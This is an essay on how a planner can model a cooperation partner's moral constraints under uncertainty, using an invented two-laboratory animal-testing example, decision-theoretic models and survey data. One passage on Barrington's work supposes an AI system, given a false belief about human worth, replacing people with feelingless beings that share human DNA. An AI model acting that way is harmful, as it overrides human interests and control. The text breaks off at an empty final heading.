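# Reasoning about a cooperation partner's moral constraints when its values are uncertain

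## The problem and the example used throughout

Reasoning about a partner's moral constraints is the problem of choosing a joint plan with someone who may refuse certain acts on principle, whatever the benefit, and who has not said which acts those are. A firm may turn down a profitable contract because of what the customer will do with the product. A doctor may join a clinic and then decline to perform one of its procedures. The other side could accurately estimate what the firm or the doctor stood to gain and still not foresee the refusal, because the refusal does not depend on the size of the gain.

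Agent A is the planner and agent B is its partner. Either may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. A wants a plan that B will accept and that does not wrong B. Asking B is often sensible, but B may never have thought about the case, may have a reason to exaggerate its objections while the two are bargaining, or may be out of reach. A then has to work from indirect evidence, such as B's past conduct and the habits of agents like B.

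### Outcomes and acts

Consequentialist values rank acts only by their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* illustrates them with a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. If the choice has no other morally relevant effects, a consequentialist surgeon must kill the healthy patient. Deontological values include rules about the acts themselves. A deontological constraint, or constraint for short, is a rule that forbids an agent from performing an act even when the act would have the better outcome. A surgeon with a constraint against killing does not kill the healthy patient.

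In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick called his moral rules side constraints, meaning that they limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of getting others to keep the same rule. On this view, a constraint against killing is different from a strong desire for fewer killings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that, under Nozick's view, a person who can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth, innocent person may not do so. An agent whose goal was to minimise killings would kill the fourth person, since one death is fewer than three. Nozick called the rival view, on which violations of rights are a bad thing to minimise, a "utilitarianism of rights".

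*Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore 2021) gives an exact test for whether a moral view contains a constraint. A view contains a constraint against a type of act if it prohibits an agent from doing one such act even to prevent two or more other agents from each doing a morally comparable one. For instance, common-sense morality contains a constraint against breaking promises because it tells people not to break a promise even to stop two others from breaking theirs. The test suits a planner well because it depends on what an agent would choose, not on the theory the agent professes.

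Constraints of this kind give their holders agent-relative reasons, which cannot be fully stated without referring to the agent who has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the idea with a phone call to a friend. If the reason to call is that it will make somebody happy, calling an equally grateful stranger would do just as well. If the reason is that it will make the caller's *own* friend happy, the reason is agent-relative, and people who are not friends with the person called do not share it. The encyclopedia's entry on deontology adds that an agent-relative obligation likewise need not give anyone else a reason to support the act. A therefore has to model B, because A may find nothing in its own values that corresponds to B's rule and cannot discover the rule by asking which plan would be best for the world.

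### Two laboratories

Two laboratories, A and B, are planning to develop a drug together. B may object to experiments on animals but has not said whether it does. In plan 1, B runs the animal experiments. In plan 2, A runs them, at some extra cost to itself. Plan 3 uses no animals and yields less for both.

| | Who runs the animal experiments | Gain to A | Gain to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | B | 10 | 8 |
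| Plan 2 | A | 9 | 8 |
| Plan 3 | nobody | 7 | 6 |
| No deal | nobody | 0 | 0 |

The figures are invented. They measure each party's gains, in things like results, money and reputation, over the no-deal outcome, which is what each gets if they reach no agreement. They leave out any constraint B may have and whatever happens to the animals.

The setup follows Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015). Ord uses "moral trade" to mean an exchange made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his opening example, Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight global poverty if Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals, gives up meat. Both think this is a good deal. Victoria and Paul are close friends who know each other's views, but A lacks this knowledge about its partner.

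Ord gives each option two scores, one for how choiceworthy it is on each party's view, and marks the option that would result without a trade. Either party can insist on that default, which rules out any option that either ranks below it. On the figures in the table, the laboratories' decision is easy, because all three plans are better than no deal for both of them and neither can do better than plan 1. The difficulty comes from what the figures omit, and Ord cautions that not every moral theory produces values that behave like numbers.

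B could hold any of several views about animals, and we could not infer which from its views about people. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book, Nozick considers a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, stringent side constraints protect human beings, but people may use animals whenever the total benefit exceeds the loss to the animals. Nozick finds utilitarianism inadequate even for animals, though he admits that he has no full theory to replace it. *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* goes much further, arguing from Kant's moral philosophy that medical experiments on animals are wrong and that people have no right to perform them. A laboratory that accepted this argument would have a principled reason to refuse plan 1.

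The difference between weighing animal suffering and having a constraint shows up in what A can do about it. Suppose that B merely counts the suffering as a bad outcome, worth 3 units in plan 1 and the same in plan 2. Plan 1 then brings B 8 − 3 = 5, less than the 6 it would get from plan 3. But if the laboratories can pay each other, A can hand over 2 units, and plan 1 comes to 8 for A and 7 for B, which both prefer to plan 3. If B instead has a constraint against experimenting on animals, the 2 units change nothing. (A much larger benefit might, if B has a threshold constraint, which gives way once the benefit is large enough. It will not if the constraint is absolute, so that no benefit can outweigh it.)

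Portmore's test also distinguishes the two cases. Suppose B could get two other laboratories to cancel comparable animal experiments by running one itself. B would run the experiment if it only weighs suffering, but decline if it has a constraint. The choices A sees may be much less informative. For example, if B is offered plan 1 and plan 3 with no payment, it picks plan 3 in both cases.

### What a mistake costs

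A might wrongly assume that B has a constraint, or miss one that B does have. To keep the calculations simple, suppose that B either has no objection to animal experiments or refuses every project that involves them, and that A can make only one proposal.

If A plays safe with plan 3 when B would have accepted plan 1, A loses 3 and B loses 2. The loss may well go unnoticed, since B accepts and the project goes ahead. If A proposes plan 1 and B objects, the project collapses, and A loses the 7 and B the 6 that plan 3 would have brought them. If B objects with probability *p*, plan 1 is worth 10(1 − *p*) to A on average, which beats a certain 7 only if *p* is below 0.3. For B, the comparison is 8(1 − *p*) against 6, and the limit is 0.25. So A should give up its favourite plan well before it thinks B is more likely than not to object. This result depends heavily on A having only one proposal.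 If A can make a second offer, a refusal may do little more than delay the project, and A can start with plan 1.

The sums also depend on B having the chance to refuse. Suppose A chooses plan 2 without telling B about the animals, and B finds out later. According to the table, B has gained 8. But if B's constraint covered joining such a project, A has led B to do something it considers forbidden, and the gain does not cancel that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick makes a similar point about overriding people's rights and paying them afterwards. Payment can make up for lost welfare, but the wrong of having used someone without consent remains.

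### Three questions

A needs to know what B's constraint is, whether it stops the project, and what the two laboratories owe to those who have no say.

The table doesn't show what B's constraint covers. The rule might apply to all animals or only to mammals, and to all experiments or only to painful ones. A flat refusal of plan 1 is consistent with any of these, so a version of the experiments that B would have accepted may go undiscovered.

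Whether the refusal ends the project depends on which other plans are available and on what B's rule forbids. B may have an own-acts constraint, which concerns only what B itself does. Plan 2 is then open, and switching to it means A loses 1 unit and B loses nothing. Or B may have a participation constraint, which also forbids it to join a project in which anyone does the act. Then only plan 3 is left. Nozick raises the issue in passing when he imagines killing an animal for the bone that makes the best baseball bat and asks whether it would be more permissible to hire someone else to do the killing. He does not pursue the question.

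The animals are the absent party in this example, meaning someone affected by an agreement who has no part in making it. B's objection, if it has one, may not protect them. Plan 2 fully satisfies an own-acts constraint and still puts animals through the experiments. If neither laboratory minds, plan 1 goes ahead and both are satisfied, but the animals are harmed. Ord sets aside effects on outsiders for most of his essay to study the gains to the traders first, which is a reasonable way to divide the work but leaves the question of outsiders open.

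It is also unclear what the animals' situation should be compared with. Without a deal, the laboratories would carry on as before, but animals that a breeder would produce specially for the project would never exist, and one could argue that a short life in a laboratory is better than none. Nozick discusses the same argument about animals raised for meat, and he answers it by imagining a couple who have an extra child in order to kill it at the age of three. The child would otherwise never have lived, yet it has claims against its parents once it exists. He thinks animals may have claims too, perhaps weaker ones, and that being bred for a purpose does not remove them. If that is right, the laboratories owe these animals more than a life that is better than never existing.

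### Where the questions arise

Before AI agents were in wide use, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) listed understanding other agents as one of the capabilities that cooperation depends on, alongside communication, commitment and institutions. Its example is two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose between problem C and problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either as long as they work on the same one. If both choose C, each gets a payoff of 1, the best result for both. If Row chooses D while Column chooses C, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5.

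Row's other payoffs are 1 if both choose D and −0.1 if Row alone chooses C. Row should therefore choose C only if it thinks the chance that Column will do so is above about 52 per cent. If Row knew Column's preferences, it would be certain that Column would choose C. Without that knowledge, Row may well choose D, and both lose even though they agree on the best outcome. The laboratories are in much the same position because, setting the constraint aside, they also agree on how good the plans are.

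Dafoe and colleagues use "preferences" broadly, to cover values, goals and utility functions, and they acknowledge that preferences are hard to learn. People may not be adequately aware of their own preferences, and they may have an incentive to misstate them when interests conflict. Constraints add another difficulty. Plans 1 and 2 are both worth 8 to B, so A could know B's payoffs exactly without knowing that B will sign one and refuse the other.

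This problem is familiar among people and organisations, but it takes a newer form when AI agents act for different principals, the people or bodies they represent. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between a principal and its own machine "vertical", and coordination between several principals, each with preferences that matter, "horizontal". An AI agent that negotiates for laboratory A with an AI agent from laboratory B faces the horizontal kind. The constraint it has to anticipate may belong to the people at B, or to B's agent if its developers trained it to refuse certain tasks. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that cooperation between machines may work quite differently from cooperation within human groups, so intuitions about human partners may mislead.

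Some partners cannot communicate, so an agent has to infer their constraints indirectly. In the extreme case, the two will never have any contact. There are still arguments for cooperating with such a partner. One is evidential cooperation, in which an agent cooperates because its own choice is evidence of what similar reasoners elsewhere choose. Without communication, B cannot turn down plan 1 and wait for a better offer. If A has missed a constraint, it will never hear a refusal, and it will go on doing its part of a plan that B would have rejected.

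## Ways to represent a constraint in a model of the partner

If A models only B's gains, it will wrongly predict that B signs plan 1. A can add the constraint to the model in at least four ways. With the figures in the table, they all predict that B refuses, so A could easily pick one without noticing that it has made a choice. But their predictions differ when the stakes are high or when nobody can be sure whether a plan breaks the rule.

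### Four representations

B's gain from plan *x* is *u*(*x*), and the number of times B breaks its rule under that plan is *v*(*x*). We assume that plan 1 counts as one violation and that plan 3 and no deal count as none. We leave plan 2 aside.

The simplest method is to delete options. A removes every plan that breaks the rule and predicts that B will take the plan with the highest *u*(*x*) among the rest. If B is offered plans 1 and 3, A predicts plan 3, because plan 1 breaks the rule. Raising B's gain from plan 1 to 25, or to a million, doesn't change the prediction, so this method models an absolute constraint. It gives no prediction when every option breaks the rule, because no options remain.

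Lexical priority fills that gap by having B choose the option with the lowest *v*(*x*) and use *u*(*x*) only to break ties. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If B had to choose between a project with 2 forbidden experiments and a gain of 3 and one with 40 forbidden experiments and a gain of 30, it would choose the first.

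*v*(*x*) should count only violations in the choice B is making now. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that deontological theories typically forbid an agent to break a rule even to stop itself from breaking the same rule five times later. If *v*(*x*) covered B's whole future, A's model would predict that B runs one experiment today to avoid running five next year.

A finite penalty works differently. B maximises *u*(*x*) − *K* × *v*(*x*), where *K* is what a violation costs in units of gain. With *K* = 20, plan 1 comes to 8 − 20 = −12 and B prefers no deal. If the gain rises to 25, plan 1 comes to 5 and B accepts. (If plan 3 is also on offer, B holds out until the gain passes 26, since plan 3 is worth 6.)

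To model a threshold constraint, A excludes plans that break the rule unless the best of them beats the best plan that follows it by more than some amount *T*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ban on torturing an innocent person that may be broken to save a thousand lives but not to save two.

| Representation | How B chooses | Plan 1 or no deal, gain of 8 | Plan 1 or no deal, gain of 25 |
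|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted options | highest *u*(*x*) among plans with *v*(*x*) = 0 | refuses | refuses |
| Lexical priority | lowest *v*(*x*), then highest *u*(*x*) | refuses | refuses |
| Penalty, *K* = 20 | highest *u*(*x*) − 20 × *v*(*x*) | refuses | accepts |
| Threshold, *T* = 20 | as with deleted options, unless a violation gains more than 20 | refuses | accepts |

A penalty of 20 and a threshold of 20 always give the same prediction when B chooses between one permitted plan and one plan with a single violation, but they can differ when a plan has several violations. If a plan involved three forbidden experiments, the penalty model would have B refuse until the gain passed 60, while a fixed threshold would have B accept once the gain passed 20. In a sliding version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this version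 may be equivalent to a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts, which would make it much like a penalty.

A should also ask which benefits count towards the threshold. Philosophers' cases involve averting disasters and measure the benefit in lives. A laboratory that would run a forbidden experiment to stop an epidemic might not run it for any sum of money, and A would badly misjudge the laboratory by measuring both benefits on the same scale. A only has to estimate where B sets the threshold, although B may not know this itself. The usual objection to thresholds, that nobody can say why they fall at a thousand lives and not at nine hundred, therefore matters less to A.

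### Constraints written as disvalues

The penalty model treats a violation as one more bad outcome. Philosophers call this consequentializing, which means rewriting a view that contains a constraint as a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts.

The disvalue has to be agent-relative, or the rewritten view will fail Portmore's test. Suppose every animal experiment counts for −20 in B's ranking, whoever runs it. B would then run one experiment to prevent two elsewhere, because −20 is better than −40. If B's own experiments count for −20 and everyone else's for −3, B declines, because −20 is worse than −6. (B would still give in if it could prevent seven experiments, which add up to −21. Only an unlimited penalty on its own acts would rule that out.)

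Philosophers dispute whether the same outcome can be worse relative to one agent than to another. Critics of such agent-relative values say that ordinary moral thinking has no place for them. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, replies that common-sense morality is committed to them because it includes rules that tell each agent to maximise something of its own. He also argues that once deontologists specify the exact form of their constraints, their theory either is agent-relative consequentialism, gives no definite guidance in cases where common sense demands some, or contains an implausible principle against aggregation.

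Others object that consequentializing gets the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems to have absolute constraints. He argues that absolutists differ from consequentialists in how they get from values to reasons for action, not in what they consider valuable. B could therefore agree that plan 1 has the best outcome and still refuse it. Tarsney makes a similar point about models that assign forbidden acts a value of minus infinity. Such a model may describe a Kantian's choices accurately, but a Kantian's reason for not lying isn't that a lie contains an infinite quantity of something bad.

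Even if A only wants to predict B, the choice of model matters because A will use it on cases it has never seen. If the model represents the constraint as a disvalue, a large enough gain can outweigh it, and it shrinks in proportion to the probability of a violation. Barrington warns that mistaking a constraint for a disvalue could be dangerous in AI design. To stop a system from replacing humanity with a larger number of happier beings, its designers might train it to believe, falsely, that humans are worth more than any number of them. The system might then look for a reason for this, settle on human DNA, and replace people with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. A system with a duty not to replace people would not need the false belief.

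### When no plan is certain to keep the rule

B can rarely be sure that a plan won't break B's rule. For example, if the rule forbids causing an animal pain, a plan that relies on anaesthetic might still break it, because anaesthetics sometimes fail. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers what believers in an absolute constraint could say about an act that has some probability of breaking it, and finds problems with every answer.

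The constraint could rule out any act whose probability *p* of breaking it is above zero. That would forbid almost everything B could do, because nearly every act has some chance of breaking, for example, a promise that B made and forgot. The constraint could instead apply only when *p* is 1, but it would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a limit between 0 and 1, but small risks that are each below the limit can add up.

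Suppose B accepts any risk of pain below 5 per cent, and two procedures each have an independent 4 per cent chance of causing pain. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, and with 17 such procedures it exceeds one half. On this model, B would sign two contracts for one procedure each but refuse a single contract for both. Few real partners would behave that way, and using the model gives A a reason to split its contracts.

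*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) gives the best-known version of the problem. As Tarsney retells it, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. His moral theory requires him to kill deliberate attackers but absolutely forbids killing people who are a threat by accident. He does not know whether either skier is acting deliberately, so he shoots only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below some limit. If the chance for each skier is just below that limit, he should shoot each one, considered separately, but he should not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is above the limit.

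One reply applies the limit to each person's risk separately. Each skier can object only to his own risk, and shooting both puts neither over the limit. Huemer tests this reply with a soldier who can end a war in different ways, assuming a limit of 10 per cent. The soldier can shoot one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the ten cities faces a risk above 10 per cent, so the rule forbids shooting the man and allows destroying the city.

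Keeping a running total of risks avoids that result, but Huemer shows that it creates serious problems for criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, millions of trials would push the total past the limit. If each juror kept a separate total, jurors who had served before might need stronger evidence to convict than newcomers on the same jury.

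Tarsney instead argues that the marksman faces two choices and should judge each one separately, with no further limit on their combined risk. This holds even if one bullet could hit both skiers, as long as the marksman could also have shot either of them alone. If he can only hit both or neither, he has a single choice and may not shoot. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but he argues that every absolutist must accept something like it. If someone may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people, it is hard to say why they may not do so a thousand times, even though somebody innocent will then almost certainly die, or why they may not press one button that does all of it at once. A few more steps lead to knowingly killing ten innocent people to save ten thousand, which absolutists rule out. They must therefore reject one of these steps, and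 Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from a thousand choices to a single choice.

### A model that rounds off small risks

Barrington's model combines lexical priority with rounding. Every outcome has an ordinary value and a deontic weight, which measures how far the agent has upheld or broken its duties. The agent calculates the expected deontic weight of each act and rounds it to the nearest multiple of a number *n* that depends on the context. It then chooses the act with the best rounded weight and breaks ties by unrounded expected value.

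Suppose each painful procedure has a weight of −1 and *n* is 0.1, so that expected weights between −0.05 and zero round to zero. A procedure with a 4 per cent risk of causing pain has an expected weight of −0.04, which rounds to zero, so B is free to decide by the gains. A 4 per cent chance of causing pain to a thousand animals has an expected weight of −40, so B refuses. A rule that ignored all probabilities below 5 per cent would allow both.

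Such a rule also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) shows this with two commanders who want to test a missile. Both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and both ignore probabilities below 0.3 per cent. Boris's missile has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting a building containing 100 civilians, so he may not fire. Doris's missile has a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting a building containing 99 civilians and a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting one containing 101, so she ignores both possibilities and fires. The expected number of deaths is 0.4 in both cases, so a model that rounds expectations treats the commanders alike.

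The model handles accumulating risks less well. The two procedures together have an expected weight of −0.08, which rounds to −0.1, so the pair fails even though each procedure passes on its own. Barrington acknowledges this problem in a footnote and suggests that the rounding could become finer once the agent has taken a risk. If *n* fell to 0.02 after the first procedure, the second one's −0.04 would no longer round to zero, and B would refuse it.

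This stops small risks from piling up, but it is much the same as a running total, and Huemer's complaint about the jurors applies to it. The model avoids the inconsistency only by making B's answer depend on B's past, so two laboratories with identical values could give different answers to the same offer because one took more risks last year. Barrington also does not specify how quickly *n* should shrink, so A could not use the model to predict when B would drop out of a long project.

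B's agreement may also be fragile. In another of Barrington's examples, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many other people will die if he does not. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. A 1 per cent risk rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. Yet he would reject doing so once he knew whether the gun would fire, whatever the answer. If it would, his duty would forbid pulling the trigger, and if it would not, he would have no reason to frighten her. This violates the sure-thing principle, though Barrington argues that it is reasonable for someone who does not judge acts by outcomes alone. A partner like Ronnie could sign a contract and then withdraw after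 the next test result, whatever the result was.

### Small credences and infinite weights

A is also unsure whether B has a constraint at all. Suppose A thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that B has an absolute constraint against plan 1, and wants to include B's interests in its own calculation. If a violation counts as −∞, the expected value of plan 1 to B is

0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞.

Raising the 8 to 8 million or lowering the 1 per cent to one in a billion would make no difference. Plan 3 surely has some tiny chance of breaking one of B's rules too (a cell culture might need serum from calves), so its expected value is also −∞, and the calculation can no longer rank the plans. If keeping a rule counts as +∞, the sums are undefined. Tarsney calls this "Pascalian paralysis".

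Giving a violation a very large finite disvalue causes a similar problem. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, imagines an act that would save ten thousand lives but that a few morally sensitive people believe a constraint forbids. The agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they are right. If we should not break constraints even to save a million lives, and we represent this by treating a violation as worse than a million deaths, then a 1 per cent chance of a violation is worse than ten thousand deaths. The agent would have to let ten thousand people die because of a constraint that very probably does not exist. Pruss thinks this is surely wrong.

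In general, the penalty *K* has to be greater than *G* for B to refuse every gain up to *G*, and *pK* has to be less than *S* to stop a credence *p* from overriding a benefit *S*. A value of *K* can meet both conditions only if *G* is less than *S*/*p*. In Pruss's case, *G* and *S*/*p* (10,000/0.01) are both one million, so no value of *K* works.

A can often avoid infinities. If B can refuse, A can treat the constraint as a chance of refusal, as it did when it had only one proposal to make, and leave B's moral loss out of the calculation. Infinities are a serious problem if B will not get a chance to refuse, or if A wants to add B's values to its own, which also requires putting both sets of values on a common scale.

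In those cases, A could cap the weight of a violation, which is the approach Huemer favours. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight *W*, one with probability *p* has the weight *pW*. With a penalty of 20, a 1 per cent credence lowers plan 1's value to B by 0.2, to 7.8, which is still above the 6 for plan 3. Huemer points out that rights can still be important enough on this view that only extreme circumstances outweigh them. But A couldn't represent a partner whose constraint is absolute, and would wrongly expect a large enough benefit to outweigh it.

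Or A could keep constraints out of the sum and test for them separately. Barrington describes an AI system in which a maximiser suggests acts and a vetoer blocks those that carry too much risk of breaking a duty. In his thesis, he proposes a similar procedure, Filtered Maximization, in which agents discard acts whose expected "duty value" is too low and choose the best of the rest by ordinary expected value. A can filter its plans in the same way, but because it does not know what B's constraint forbids, it needs to set a limit on the probability of a violation. If the limit is 5 per cent, plan 1 passes when A's credence is 1 per cent and fails when it is 10 per cent, however large the gains are.

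Under a bare limit, risks of 0.1 per cent and 4.9 per cent are equally acceptable. A can fix this by also counting a finite penalty for each possible violation when it compares the plans that pass. Barrington's model is similar, since he holds that breaking a duty is generally bad as well as wrong. For a partner who cannot refuse, this combination seems better than either a cap or a limit alone. The limit should apply to the project as a whole, because A often decides how to divide the work and could otherwise make any plan pass by splitting it up. Even so, A has little guidance in choosing the limit, and a long enough series of small risks will exceed it.

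### A partner who is unsure whether its rule applies

B may also be unsure what its own constraint covers. Suppose plan 1 uses fish larvae, and B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the constraint covers them.

With a penalty of 20, plan 1 is worth 8 − 0.3 × 20 = 2 to B, so it prefers plan 3. It would choose plan 1 only if its credence were below 10 per cent. With an infinite penalty, B would reject plan 1 if it had any doubt.

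Tarsney derives a different limit from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. His example is a person who has tickets for a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise ranks above both, and breaking one ranks below both. Painting dominates the game if the probability that he promised is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, the game gives him a better chance of reaching at least 20, and neither option dominates.

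By the same reasoning, B must choose plan 3 over plan 1 if it is at least 50 per cent confident that the constraint applies. At 30 per cent, dominance allows either choice. Tarsney presents this as a minimum requirement and accepts that it looks too lax for serious constraints, since a judge should not punish someone with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. A therefore cannot infer from dominance alone that B will accept plan 1 at 30 per cent.

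The figure of 0.5 also depends on the assumption that complying with a constraint is an achievement that ranks above any ordinary gain. If refusing a forbidden experiment just leaves B with the 6 from plan 3, then plan 3 dominates only when B is certain that the constraint applies, because otherwise plan 1 has some chance of yielding 8. Tarsney notes that the assumption about compliance is unnecessary when the agent is uncertain enough about the value of its options in general, and that the limit can then fall arbitrarily close to zero.

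A should keep its doubts about B's values separate from B's own doubts. If A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B firmly objects to experiments on fish larvae, it should expect a refusal with that probability, and evidence about larvae will not change B's answer. If A knows that B is 30 per cent confident that the experiments are wrong, A may be able to predict B's answer, and new evidence could reverse it. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to doubts about facts and doubts about morality. The person with the tickets may not remember whether he made a promise, or he may remember making it under strong painkillers and wonder whether it binds him. A should respond differently to these two kinds of doubt, because an experiment might help show whether fish larvae feel pain but could not settle whether a principle B adopted with mammals in mind should extend to them.

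## What to assume about a partner before seeing it act

The probabilities used for A so far have been made up. For a real planner that hasn't yet seen B act, the obvious source is how common a constraint is among agents like B. If A can make only one proposal, it should drop plan 1 once the chance that B objects passes 30 per cent, so it should keep plan 1 if the base rate is 20 per cent and drop it if the rate is 40 per cent.

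### Surveys of philosophers

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. Skeptic Ink's *Biggest ever survey of philosophers results* (2013) reprints the 2009 answers. Of 931 respondents, 25.9 per cent accepted or leaned toward deontology, 23.6 per cent consequentialism, and 18.2 per cent virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or outcomes. The remaining 32.3 per cent gave another answer.

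These labels would not help A much. Half of the respondents picked neither of the two views that A wants to tell apart, and many philosophers hold more than one. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 32.1 per cent of 1,741 philosophers endorsed deontology, but only 19.7 per cent endorsed it alone, so nearly four in ten of the deontologists also endorsed one of its rivals.

A learns more from questions about particular acts. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In 2009, 68.2 per cent of the philosophers thought one ought to turn it, and 7.6 per cent thought one ought not to. In 2020, the figures were 63.4 and 13.3 per cent, but that survey covered a wider group. For comparable departments, PhilPapers gives 66.2 and 11.9 per cent. In the footbridge case, where pushing a man off a bridge will save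 the five, 22 per cent were for pushing and 56 per cent were against.

PhilPapers also shows how the two answers go together, for the 1,401 respondents it counted as accepting or rejecting each act:

| | Accepts pushing | Rejects pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts switching | 370 | 690 |
| Rejects switching | 7 | 334 |

Almost half of these philosophers accept turning the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but reject pushing one person to their death to save five. They care about outcomes, or they would have no reason to turn the trolley, but they also seem to have a constraint that rules out pushing. A would wrongly expect them to push if it called them consequentialists, and would wrongly expect them to leave the trolley alone if it called them deontologists and took that to mean that they never sacrifice anyone.

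The label also misses many people who have constraints. About 975 respondents were against pushing, but only 558 endorsed deontology, so at least about 417 of those against pushing did not endorse it. A should therefore ask which acts B refuses, and how much would have to be at stake before B gave way, rather than whether B is a deontologist.

The share of people who consider an act impermissible varies widely from act to act, even within one profession. In the 2020 survey, 13 per cent of philosophers considered first-trimester abortion impermissible, compared with 19 per cent for human genetic engineering and 75 per cent for capital punishment. But judgements about different acts can be related. Of the respondents who rejected switching, 98 per cent also rejected pushing, so A can be fairly confident that someone who refuses the milder act will refuse the harsher one. A can't safely infer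 that someone who accepts the milder act will accept the harsher one, because 65 per cent of those who accepted switching still rejected pushing.

### Judgements in 42 countries

Philosophers are an unusual group. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from a much larger one, collected between June 2017 and March 2019 through the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors saw the two cases above and a third, called Loop, in which the side track leads to a worker whose body will stop the trolley before it can reach the five. For each case, they chose what a man in the picture should do.

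Averaged over the countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country. Awad and colleagues point to two differences between the switch case and the footbridge. On the footbridge, the man's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and pushing him takes physical force. A planner that looked only at who dies would miss both differences. In Loop, the worker's body stops the trolley, but nobody has to push him. Support falls further between Loop and the footbridge than between the switch case and Loop, so force may matter more to people than whether the death is the means of saving the five.

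Participants in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice someone than those in China or Japan. Across countries, willingness was higher where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations of 0.67 for the switch case, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. Earlier research found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others. Awad and colleagues suggest that this explains the pattern, because seeming untrustworthy does more harm where friends are hard to replace. They leave open whether this pressure changes what people believe or only what they are willing to express. If it changes only what they express, a partner's stated objection may be a poor guide to what it would do unobserved.

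The participants were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men. Among the participants, 51 per cent supported pushing, compared with 22 per cent of the philosophers. Part of the gap exists because the philosophers could decline to take a side, but leaving out those who did raises their figure only to 28 per cent. A would therefore start with very different expectations depending on which group it thought B resembled.

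### From a survey answer to a refusal

These surveys give A less information than it needs. All of the trolley questions ask about killing one person to save five, so an answer against pushing could come from an absolute constraint or from a threshold constraint that would permit pushing to save ten. The questions also ask what someone ought to do, which may differ from what the respondent would do. They concern emergencies among strangers, whereas A is proposing a contract.

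The philosophers' views on eating animals are closer to the laboratories' problem. Of those who gave a single answer, 40 per cent thought it wrong to eat meat. Suppose A has no better evidence and starts from that figure. Some of these people will be weighing the animals' suffering, and would accept plan 1 if the alternative was no deal. Others may object to killing animals for food but not for medicine. If half of the 40 per cent have a constraint that covers medical experiments, the chance of a refusal is 20 per cent and A should propose plan 1. If four-fifths do, the chance is 32 per cent and A should propose plan 3. A cannot tell from the survey which fraction is right.

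B is a laboratory negotiating to develop a drug, so it has probably already thought about animal testing, and if it had a strict rule against it, it might never have opened the talks. A should therefore lower its survey-based estimate of the chance that B objects, perhaps by a lot. A might also expect fewer objections to a plan that uses fish larvae than to one that uses cats, because in the 2020 survey 89 per cent of philosophers thought that at least some cats are conscious, compared with 65 per cent for fish and 35 per cent for flies.

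### What an AI partner's developer publishes

If B is an AI agent, A may be able to read its rules. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Each describes how the developer wants its models to behave. A company's code of conduct is the nearest human equivalent.

A published rule is evidence of what the model will do, but the model may not follow it. In a method called Constitutional AI, developers give a model requests that tend to produce harmful answers, have it criticise and revise its answers using the constitution, and then train the final model on the revised answers. The final model therefore learns from examples, which may include nothing like the case A has in mind. The developer may also have changed the document since training the model, or written it partly to reassure the public.

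A usually learns more from finding a rule than from finding none. As an invented example, suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B's agent would refuse to plan animal experiments, and that developers publish a rule against it for half of the agents that would refuse and for 5 per cent of those that would not. If A finds the rule, the probability of a refusal rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.04), or 71 per cent. If A finds no rule, the probability falls only to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.76), or 12 per cent, because half of the agents that would refuse have no published rule.

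### Whether trained principles carry over to new cases

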